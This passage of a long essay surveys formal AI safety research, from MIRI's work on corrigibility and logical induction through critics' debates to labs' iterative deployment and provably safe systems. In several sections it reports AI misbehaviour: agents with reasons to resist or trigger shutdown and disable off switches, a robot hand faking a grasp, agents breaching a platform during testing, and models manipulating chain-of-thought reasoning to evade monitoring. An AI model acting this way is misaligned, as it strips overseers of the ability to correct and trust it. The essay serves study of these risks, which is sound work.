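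A commenter on LessWrong objected that there were countless other ways to model a self-improving AI, such as an economy or a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions. A theorem about either seemed unlikely to help with the AI that people eventually built. The commenter argued that, to justify the work, MIRI would have to show that its model was more than just one of perhaps ten billion equally likely candidates, and suggested waiting until it was clearer what advanced AI would look like.

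Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a paper on how an economy could build another economy while keeping its basic values fixed. He wanted an exact model to start from, so that people could say precisely what it failed to do. He gave the example of AIXI, which had been useful because it let him state his objections to it much more formally.

That is a fair defence of the work as a way of learning about the problem, but it doesn't show that the lessons will apply to the machines people build. Chess is also a favourable comparison, because its rules were complete before anyone wrote a program to play it. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to play at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The network learned from the ratings of a program that did search, however, and perfect play is still the standard for deciding which of its moves are mistakes. A theory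 of ideal reasoning might similarly help people judge a trained AI, but only if someone can work out what the ideal would do in a given case.

### From one puzzle to an agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) extended the programme well beyond Löb's theorem. Its questions were how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein considered ordinary program verification crucial but left it out because many other people were working on it.

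Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the need for theory with an experiment in which a computer search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features its designers thought relevant would not have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that even extensive testing, together with a feeling that the system will keep working, is not enough for a machine more intelligent than its makers.

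They wanted designers to have a formal understanding of precisely what problem a system is meant to solve and why that particular system should solve it. Explaining why the system should work would have to wait for a practical design, but work on understanding the problem could begin immediately. They acknowledged that engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them, but argued that theory must come first where mistakes could cost lives.

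One example from the research programme is a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. A programmer can define diamond exactly, as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. But a capable machine may learn that the world is better described by quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects. It would then have to work out what counts as diamond in a description that does not mention it. If this is hard for diamond, it will be much harder for human flourishing. The difficulty remains if the machine learns its goals from people, because those goals must keep their meaning as its picture of the world changes.

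### The off switch, the market and the five-dollar bill

Three later pieces of work show what the agenda produced. In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong took up error correction. They wanted an agent that lets people switch it off and does not try to influence whether they do. An agent that expects to gain 10 points by working and none by being switched off has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. If its designers make being switched off worth 20 points, it has a reason to get someone to press it.

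Armstrong proposed a correction that makes the two outcomes always worth the same to the agent. Here, the agent would receive 10 bonus points for being switched off. It then has no reason to prevent or cause the press, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. It will cut the switch's cable if the cable is in its way and cutting it saves a moment's work, and it may build helpers that have no switch. "Corrigibility" concludes that none of the proposals it examines meets all its requirements, even in this simple setting.

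In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues had more success with a question about uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, so it gives no way to decide how confident to be that a very distant digit of π is a 7 before anyone has calculated it. The sensible answer seems to be 10%, even though the digit is not random.

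Garrabrant and colleagues treated such beliefs as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Their criterion, logical induction, requires that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents, a simple trader could profit indefinitely by selling such shares, so the price must eventually settle near 10 cents. The team proved that an algorithm can meet this criterion and that many other desirable properties follow from it. For example, the reasoner comes to trust its own future beliefs in most cases. This is compatible with Löb's theorem because such trust falls short of proof.

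The logical induction algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Its theorems describe what happens eventually but not how long it takes, so a developer cannot use them to check whether a particular AI is well calibrated today. Even so, logical induction is the programme's clearest success, because it replaced a vague question with an exact criterion that a machine can provably satisfy.

*Embedded Agency*, a series by Garrabrant and Abram Demski announced in MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), mostly described what remained confusing. Standard theories treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who is separate from the world on the screen. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about, and it is too small to hold a complete model of that world, which would have to include the AI itself.

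This leads to strange errors. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and looks for proofs about what each choice would get it. It might first find a proof of "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". It then takes the $5. Since it never takes the $10, the claim about the $10 is true in formal logic, where any "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Finding the proof makes the statement true, and Löb's theorem explains how such a proof can exist. Garrabrant and Demski had no general account of how an agent should reason about actions it will not take.

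They also included the danger that a system built to pursue one goal may develop a part that pursues another. In a 2018 fundraising post, MIRI described several of its recent public results as relatively small and ranked them below a forthcoming paper on this danger by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. That paper applied the idea to machine learning, where training might produce a model with its own goals, and it became one of the programme's most direct contributions to research on trained systems.

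### What outsiders made of it

In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022), Rice and Manheim called this line of work one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. The most thorough outside assessment came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. MIRI submitted five recent papers and results it considered especially noteworthy. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the work between them, and Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk for the foundation, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

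The reviewers found most of MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. An exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that made progress on self-trust inside a working proof assistant. Its outside reviewer considered it technically impressive. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

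The review has some weaknesses as a measure of quality. The selection favoured newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, however good the work was, unless they had much more time to discuss it. Outside academics did not see one of the five results, logical induction, because the team had not yet written it up.

A year later a leading machine-learning researcher reviewed that result very positively, and the foundation increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that its advisers' views on balance still left it sceptical, but that it now saw a stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

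The advisers' judgement of the work's relevance has held up better than the comparison with a student. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning has produced all the leading AI systems.

In 2017, Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people to align early advanced AI if researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered the figure to about 10% because he expected other research, especially on training AI to reason in ways that people approve of, to solve much of the problem. He had found no case of anyone using a complete theory of ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in an actual AI system. AIXI had been around for well over a decade, and the strongest evidence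 he reported of its usefulness was that two accomplished researchers found it inspiring.

He still wanted some of the work to continue, because few others would pay for it and he thought a 10% chance of significant help with a problem this serious was worth some money. He also took seriously that MIRI's researchers, whom he respected, were much more optimistic than he was.

Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, answered that he did not expect an advanced AI's code to be free of bugs or proven safe. He worried about early design choices that look minor but are hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, and the choice was still causing security holes decades later. He cited the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as examples of useful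 basic theory.

This is a good argument for basic theory in general. But Dewey doubted whether MIRI's theory would describe the systems that people actually built, and a list of successful theories cannot settle that. The examples also differ from MIRI's work in that an engineer can calculate the Shannon capacity of a particular telephone line, while nobody can calculate how far a particular language model departs from an ideal embedded agent.

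### The field divides

In June 2016, while Open Philanthropy was completing its review, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors published a paper that took a different approach to AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described problems that researchers could study by experiment with the learning systems they already had. Its example was a cleaning robot trained by reward. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might try something dangerous while learning, or fail in a building unlike the one where it trained. Its designers also need a way to supervise it when they cannot check every job.

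MIRI approaches the same robot differently. *Corrigibility* writes the agent's goal as a formula and asks which formula would make the agent accept correction. Amodei and his co-authors began with a machine that has learned from rewards, and whose designers may not know exactly what its goal is. That machine's mistakes are less dramatic, but researchers can observe them and test a remedy the same week.

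Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Amodei, Olah, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, all co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. They were well qualified to judge whether MIRI's theory would help with machine learning, but they were also committed to a competing approach. Christiano had helped to refine the tiling results at MIRI workshops in 2012 and 2013, and was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's research. By early 2017 he was at OpenAI and was developing prosaic alignment, which aims to align AI built with known machine-learning methods. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to an explanation of why he and MIRI were pursuing different directions.

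In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on systems descended from current machine learning. MIRI (2016) said that the $500,000 grant, its largest to date, would support research on both agendas. Open Philanthropy doubted that MIRI would have much advantage on the second agenda, because only one member of its staff, a recent hire, had hands-on experience of machine learning.

Researchers outside MIRI took up some of the problems it posed more readily than its mathematics, and they often found its exact statement of a problem more useful than its attempted solution. Dewey noted that researchers at Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley were publishing on corrigibility and on how to specify values, while MIRI's work on ideal reasoning had few strong advocates among AI researchers.

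### From theorems to policy

In 2017 MIRI began another research programme. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described its purpose as "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. The update invited software engineers to join and announced that MIRI would keep new results private by default, partly for fear that publishing them would help others build powerful AI sooner. This secrecy may have been prudent, but it left outsiders unable to check the work or build on it.

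MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020) reported limited progress and quoted Soares's statement that the research directions begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in them to make them their main effort. Staff explained that MIRI was scaling back only the 2017 programme and was still working on agent foundations, although people often take the statement as MIRI's verdict on its mathematics. Most of the failed work was never published, so readers cannot tell how much its failure shows about exact methods.

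By 2024 MIRI had lost confidence in technical research more generally. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI turned to policy and public communication, hoping to slow or stop the development of more powerful AI. An exact theory of AI may be possible but come too late, and MIRI had found over a decade of work that progress towards one was slow.

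### Who continues

The mathematical work continues on a small scale. Recent work on language models that improve themselves often cites the Löbian obstacle as a limit on what a system can verify about its successors, then takes a different approach. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust over a limited period. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, groups MIRI's work with other conditional results about idealised agents. It considers it an open question how safety requirements can survive long chains of updates to real agents.

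*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to the probabilistic problem that the tiling paper left open. It starts from Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and studies agents that follow whatever plan they would have chosen before learning which situation they were in. If such an agent chooses its whole plan at once, and the world rewards only its behaviour and not the way it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any behaviour that a modification could produce was already available as a plan.

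Demski and colleagues did not find this result very satisfying, because no realistic agent can settle every future decision in one huge calculation. An agent that decides one step at a time can fall into traps. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and it would gain from a modification that forced it to press green. To prove that such an agent would not modify itself, the researchers had to assume that it never faces a trap like this. They called that assumption bold and unjustifiable, and looked for better ones, for instance by limiting each modification to a single future decision.

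They describe their results as sketches that are still far from offering much practical advice. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, goes one step further by letting the agent be slightly wrong about what its future self will choose. A small error of this kind adds an error of the same size to the final result. These errors could still add up over many modifications, as in Yudkowsky's original argument, unless they shrank as the agent learned.

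## The case for learning from working systems

MIRI's slow progress would not have surprised its early critics, who told it between 2010 and 2013 that its plan would not work. Some thought nobody could prove that an AI is safe in the open world. Others thought such a proof would not help or would come too late. A few years later, researchers who took the danger as seriously as MIRI did argued that safety methods had to suit the kind of AI companies were building. Most of these critics recommended working on imperfect systems and improving the safeguards along the way, but for separate reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

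### Proof and the open world

In 2008 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, helped fund OpenCog, an open-source project led by the researcher Ben Goertzel. The project aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Two years later, readers of Goertzel's blog told him they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they thought building AGI without a proof of Friendliness was equivalent to killing everybody. He replied in an October 2010 essay, available on the website of IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. He used the name "Scary Idea" for their belief that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring about the end of the human race.

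Goertzel had not found a clear argument for this idea, so he put one together from four premises. The first was that a random mind would probably not care about people. The second was that human values are fragile, so an AI with a rough copy of them would soon stop respecting the originals. The third was that a capable enough AI will probably improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene. The fourth was that this process will very likely end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design. Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust because they had changed a great deal over history. He considered a sudden takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual.

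He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. A theorem about a computation applies to a physical machine only under assumptions about physics, which physicists sometimes revise. Nobody knew how to define "safety" as a precise goal, G, that a theorem could include. People know their values mostly through practice and empathy, so an AI would learn them best by interacting with people, and that process is hard to formalise. Finally, he suspected that any highly intelligent system with a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. His own design for a provably safe AI, called GOLEM, needed far too much computation to build.

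The worry about physics applies equally to an engineer's calculations for a bridge, which people still cross. Unpredictability is also less of a problem than it seems, as Deep Blue showed. The missing G is a much more serious problem. Yudkowsky listed it in 2005 as the step from a human intention to an invariant, but he expected a formal solution and Goertzel did not.

Goertzel's alternative was to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Scientists would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. The plan is safe only if the early systems cannot rapidly make themselves superhuman, so it depends on his forecast of gradual progress. That forecast has held up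 so far, since language models took years to get from writing passable paragraphs to carrying out research projects.

Goertzel added that while we wait, people die every day of things that advanced AI might cure. One commenter had compared building AGI without certainty to committing the Holocaust, and Goertzel retorted that refusing to build it would kill his grandmother. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would lose 60 million lives. But a delay that cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million of the people now alive, on average, without counting later generations. The deaths during a delay are therefore a good argument against waiting only if waiting does little to reduce the risk. It also helps to compare the risk from AI with the dangers people would face without it. Muehlhauser and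 Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, began their debate by agreeing that humanity was already on a risky course.

### What a checked proof would leave out

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he wrote *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* to explain why GiveWell did not recommend the institute. He granted the institute much more than Goertzel had. He asked readers to suppose that it had built an AI vastly more intelligent than people, that it had a formal argument that the AI's goals were Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. Karnofsky thought that if the institute then switched the AI on, the chance of disaster would still be over 90%.

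The proof might contain a mistake or define safety wrongly, as still happens in cryptography after decades of practice. The designers might express their values correctly and find that such a powerful AI caused a catastrophe by pursuing them. Or the goal might be fine but the AI's model of the world might be wrong in a way that appeared only after the AI had greatly changed its surroundings. By the institute's own reasoning, even a small error in any of these could be fatal. Karnofsky's argument rested on his belief that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them and learn from the results.

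Yudkowsky replied that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those experts would miss something. Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for his estimate, but modest assumptions are enough to reach it. Suppose that a design depends on 22 separate judgements that no one can test, and that experts get each one right nine times out of ten. The chance that they get all 22 right is 0.9^22, or just under 10%. If they get each one right 99 times out of 100, the chance rises to 80%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how reliable expert judgement can be without experiments, and in most fields experts become that reliable through experiments.

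Yudkowsky also said that Karnofsky might be attacking a caricature in which the proof alone makes an AI safe. In his view, most of the safety came from choosing the right thing to prove, since most goals that look good at first glance would be deadly even if an AI followed them perfectly. This answers the charge that he trusted proof too much, but it makes safety depend even more on judgements that nobody can test.

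Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI", modelled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user then decides whether to follow it. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would do best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought a very capable tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it would not be trying to bring anything about. People could even use it to work out how to build a safe agent.

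Yudkowsky thought that a tool that displays plans for people to approve seemed safe only because the idea was described in plain English. There are far too many possible plans to display, so the tool must choose which to show and how to explain them, and its designers must give it a standard for choosing. Even a standard of leaving the user with accurate beliefs can lead to harm. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient, in despair, commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. Human approval also offers little protection when nobody can check the plan. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, its users may have to trust that the protein will work.

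He also doubted that software would naturally develop into tools. Cars change their fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders far faster than any person could approve them. Language models have since developed much as he expected. The early ones were close to what Karnofsky had in mind, since they produced text that a person could use or ignore. But people want work done as well as described, and developers have since trained the models to operate computers and carry out projects themselves.

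In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons. One was that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, might make effective agents much easier to build than effective tools. He had also assumed that people would usually be able to see how a system reached its conclusions, but deep learning made this extremely hard. He still saw some potential in tools, but had become more doubtful that the approach was feasible. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he now works at Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy. None of this weakens his original objection to switching on a powerful machine that no one has been able to test.

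### A theory that comes too late

In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala accept for the sake of argument that a perfect theory might work, but question whether it would be ready in time. They argue that a team that has to derive its AI from theory will be slower than teams that use whatever works, so one of those teams would probably build AGI first. Even a design with a proof would pick up compromises and errors when people implemented it, so it would need the same imperfect safeguards as any other AI.

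Fox preferred a 10% chance of achieving 100% safety less than a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety. The first plan succeeds with probability 0.10 × 1 = 10%, and the second with probability 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%. His figures were only illustrative, and he wanted people to work on both plans at once. Suppose that in the 90% of cases where the theory is late, someone builds an AI without it, and the imperfect safeguards have a 16% chance of working. The total chance of success is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16, or about 24%.

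Yudkowsky disputed the second 40%. He had seen many people propose safeguards that they thought might have a 40% chance of working, and he was sure that the real chance was zero. He argued that errors compound. For an AI to have a 40% chance of surviving a billion changes to itself, the risk at each change must be below about one in a billion. Someone who gives a vague plan a 40% chance is claiming that level of reliability, usually without noticing. Yudkowsky added that people who are content with 40% never examine their plan closely enough to find out that it is hopeless. He advised them to pick one part of the problem and solve it in a way that let them know they had solved it.

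If Yudkowsky was right, Fox's 16% was really close to zero, and a perfect theory was the better bet, however unlikely. But Fox did not have to be sure that Yudkowsky was wrong. If there is a chance q that imperfect safeguards are worthless, their chance of success is 16% × (1 − q), which is higher than the theory's 10% as long as q is below 37.5%. Fox thought an intuitive "99%" should be read as 70%. With q at 70%, the safeguards' chance of success is only about 5%, half the theory's. Adding them to the theory would still raise the overall chance of success from 10% to about 14%, unless they took too many researchers away from it or made developers overconfident.

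In the discussion that followed, another participant suggested surrounding an AI with several layers of protection, such as alarms that go off if it breaks a rule. Yudkowsky accepted alarms as a fallback, because they might show that a design was unsafe while its makers could still abandon it. He called it suicidal to detect a problem, correct it and announce that the AI was back on track. The correction may remove the behaviour that set off the alarm without removing its cause. Developers of trained AI now make such corrections routinely.

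Fox was right that companies using whatever worked would build powerful AI first. MIRI's theory is still unfinished, so imperfect safeguards are the only ones available for these systems, whether or not they will be enough.

### Safety for the AI that people build

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and colleagues, shared much of MIRI's concern about powerful AI. In November 2016 he argued that researchers should concentrate on prosaic AGI, his term for AI that could match human behaviour and was built with known techniques and much more computing power, without any fundamentally new understanding of how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%. He also guessed that an hour of alignment research might be worth ten times as much if AI came within 15 years as it would if AI came later, and prosaic AGI was more likely if AI came soon.

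One of his examples was a company run by a computer that had been trained by reinforcement learning to make a profit. The company might sell better products than its rivals, but it might also manipulate politicians and extort money. Its shareholders would benefit only while they kept control of the computer's hardware and reward. Developers could train an AI to maximise something easy to measure, but had no way to train it to do what people wanted. They might agree to use only limited AI that they could control, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

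Christiano thought that seeing the finished machine might make developers several times more efficient, but would not take them from having no idea how to align it to knowing how, so they could not simply wait for it. He thought they could start immediately, because a method that worked for any plausible version of the technology would already be a large advance. If the right method depended on details nobody yet knew, researchers could bet on the most likely version. If that bet had a one-in-four chance of being right, knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most four times as productive.

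Some people at MIRI believed that aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible. Christiano replied that they could not be confident of this, because they would have to rule out every method anyone might invent. He compared this to showing that nobody can break into a computer system. He added that if the problem was impossible, strong evidence of that would be extremely valuable, because it might persuade developers to coordinate or to choose a different kind of AI. MIRI has since come to favour restricting AI, but nobody has shown that aligning trained systems is impossible.

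This approach produced reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the robot's reward. About 900 comparisons were enough. A weakness of the method is that it rewards what people approve of, which can differ from what they want. In another task, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

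Christiano's 10% now looks too low, since developers built today's leading systems largely by scaling up known methods. His argument shows that a safety method for some other kind of machine will not help much if companies build systems like these, which was also the main criticism Open Philanthropy's advisers made of MIRI's mathematics. It does not show that these systems can be made safe.

### The alchemy dispute

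Machine-learning researchers argued about rigour in December 2017, with little reference to superintelligence. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley had won a test-of-time prize for a paper at NIPS, the field's main conference. Rahimi said in the prize talk that "Machine learning has become alchemy", as the technology news site Synced (2017) reported. He granted that alchemy had produced useful things, including glassmaking and metallurgy. But he said machine learning was beginning to affect health care and public debate, and he wanted to live in a society whose systems rested on thorough, verifiable knowledge.

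One of his examples was batch normalisation, a technique that makes networks train faster by rescaling the numbers passing between layers. Almost everyone used it, and the usual explanation was that it kept the inputs to each layer from shifting during training. A year later, researchers at MIT found that this was not why it worked. Both sides could cite this example. The field had made good use of a technique it did not understand, but it had also believed a false explanation for years because people could use the technique without a true one.

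Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. Inventors built telescopes before scientists understood optics, and steam engines before anyone worked out thermodynamics. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice.

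LeCun also gave an example of how demanding guarantees can do harm. Neural networks often worked well, but researchers dropped them for more than ten years, partly because no one could prove that training would converge on a good solution. They turned instead to methods with better theorems. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there. He listed random features, the subject of the prizewinning paper, among the inferior methods as a dig at the paper.

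This is strong evidence that people who insist on proof may end up studying the wrong machines. The telescopes and steam engines show that people can make something work before they understand it, but they are less relevant to safety. A telescope that doesn't work harms nobody, and engineers could learn from a burst boiler because the damage was local.

Although he had used the word "alchemy", Rahimi conceded in *Response to Yann LeCun* that alchemical methods were important because they sped researchers up and fixed immediate problems. He also said that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He was asking for simple experiments and simple theorems that would help people with good intuitions pass those intuitions on to newcomers. He wanted understanding that lets people predict what a system will do, and LeCun did not object to that. They disagreed mainly about whether a field should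 be embarrassed to go ahead without it.

### How the laboratories justify iteration

The leading AI companies have since made learning from working systems their official method. A developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and releases it, sometimes to a small group first. The developer then monitors how people use the model and changes the training or safeguards for the next model.

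OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, gives the reasoning most fully. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers can only practise for the jump by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld the language model GPT-2 in 2019. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

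OpenAI tries to limit the risks of this approach by testing models before and after release and combining several layers of safeguards. If a model's risks become unacceptable, it may restrict the model to trusted users or release only the model's outputs. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which matters because the method depends on how well those lessons carry over.

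Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that OpenAI had already practised iterative deployment with GPT-2, which it released in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. He also objected that the new statement seemed to favour releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). Gradual release is compatible with very different standards of evidence, since a company could require evidence that each stage is safe before releasing it, or continue until someone shows that a stage is unsafe.

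Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, similarly assumes that progress will be gradual. Under this assumption, which it calls "approximate continuity", AI will not suddenly become much more capable without a correspondingly large increase in inputs such as computing power. This lets the company's researchers test their safety methods on each generation of AI and find out which assumptions no longer hold. They want methods that fit into current machine learning, so that they could use them at short notice if powerful AI came soon. They also plan to use monitoring and access controls, which are meant to limit the damage if a model turns out to be misaligned.

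Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes two ways to guide a model: giving it clear rules and decision procedures, or cultivating good values and judgement it can apply itself. Anthropic generally prefers the second, and tries to give Claude reasons for the rules it does impose. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, for example to rank the model's responses.

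A proof can show that a program obeys the infusion pump's dose limit, but no one can prove that a model has "genuine care and ethical motivation", which is part of what the constitution means by good values. Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. In return, the model can handle situations that no one imagined when writing the rules. In 2001, Yudkowsky used the example of the two driving factions to make a similar case for giving an AI the purpose behind a rule.

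Anthropic keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would do severe harm, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where a lack of fixed commitments would encourage people to manipulate the model. One such rule forbids helping with biological weapons. Advocates of exact methods would choose many of the same cases. But the rule is only more exact than the rest of Claude's constitution, and training a model on it does not guarantee that the model will obey. Partly for this reason, Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, so that people can correct any values that training got wrong.

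In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the study of these systems largely an experimental science, in which each large training run is an experiment whose results sometimes surprise the people running it. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and he thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Goertzel had wanted such a theory before anyone decided whether to go further, but the companies have gone further without one.

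Pachocki describes two ways of training a model to behave well. The first is to reward good behaviour, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in 2026, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits. The second is to build on the good behaviour already present in the text the model learns from. But training the model hard on very difficult goals may then teach it to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves those goals.

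Since neither method is reliable, Pachocki considers checking the results arguably more important than the methods. OpenAI's main way of checking is to read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Developers avoid rewarding or punishing this text, so that training gives the model no direct reason to leave anything out of it. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

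He therefore wants companies to scale up AI only as fast as their confidence in its safety justifies, with outside auditors or governments enforcing the standard. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. He also wants increasingly automated research to produce new theories and safety methods. OpenAI's 2025 statement mentions a possibility MIRI would have recognised, that more capable AI might help with formal verification, which has been impractical for people to do on a large scale.

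## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

MIRI had hoped to understand an AI well enough to prove things about its reasoning. Deep learning made that look much harder, because nobody can identify a model's goals by inspecting its billions of weights, but it also produced systems that can write programs and search for proofs. In the early 2020s a second group of researchers revived the demand for guarantees. They accept that a powerful AI may remain opaque and possibly untrustworthy, so they want proofs about something simpler that it produces, such as a program, a small controller or a proposed action. The AI can supply the proof itself, as long as a trusted checker verifies it.

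This approach draws partly on the work of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who argued that AI should be "provably beneficial" to people. Russell and his colleagues studied a game in which a person and a machine share one goal but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it by watching, asking and accepting correction. Suppose the machine estimates that a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −12 points to the person. Going ahead is worth −1 on average, and giving up is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 5 on average, because a person who knows the plan's value will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The machine therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, which MIRI's researchers had struggled to achieve in 2015. That reason disappears if the machine becomes certain of what the person wants, and it weakens if the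 person often decides wrongly.

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, also at Berkeley, asked how engineers could verify systems that contain trained parts. Engineers can't prove that a neural network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can define a pedestrian exactly in terms of camera pixels. But they can specify that the whole car must stay clear of obstacles, and then work out which recognition errors the other sensors and the brakes can tolerate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) built on both lines of work, and Russell and Seshia were among its co-authors.

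### Code that carries its own proof

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made a bolder proposal in *Provably safe systems*, calling for powerful computers that run only programs with a proof of safety. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro is a computer scientist who has long written about the dangers of self-improving AI.

Their starting point is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. The author of a program attaches a proof that it meets a stated specification, and the receiver checks the proof instead of trusting the author. An infusion pump that worked this way would accept a new dosing program only if it came with something like the two-step argument that T never exceeds L. If an attacker removed the line that checks T + d ≤ L, the proof would no longer fit the program, and the pump would reject it. The checker can be very small,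 and Tegmark and Omohundro point to one for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines of Python.

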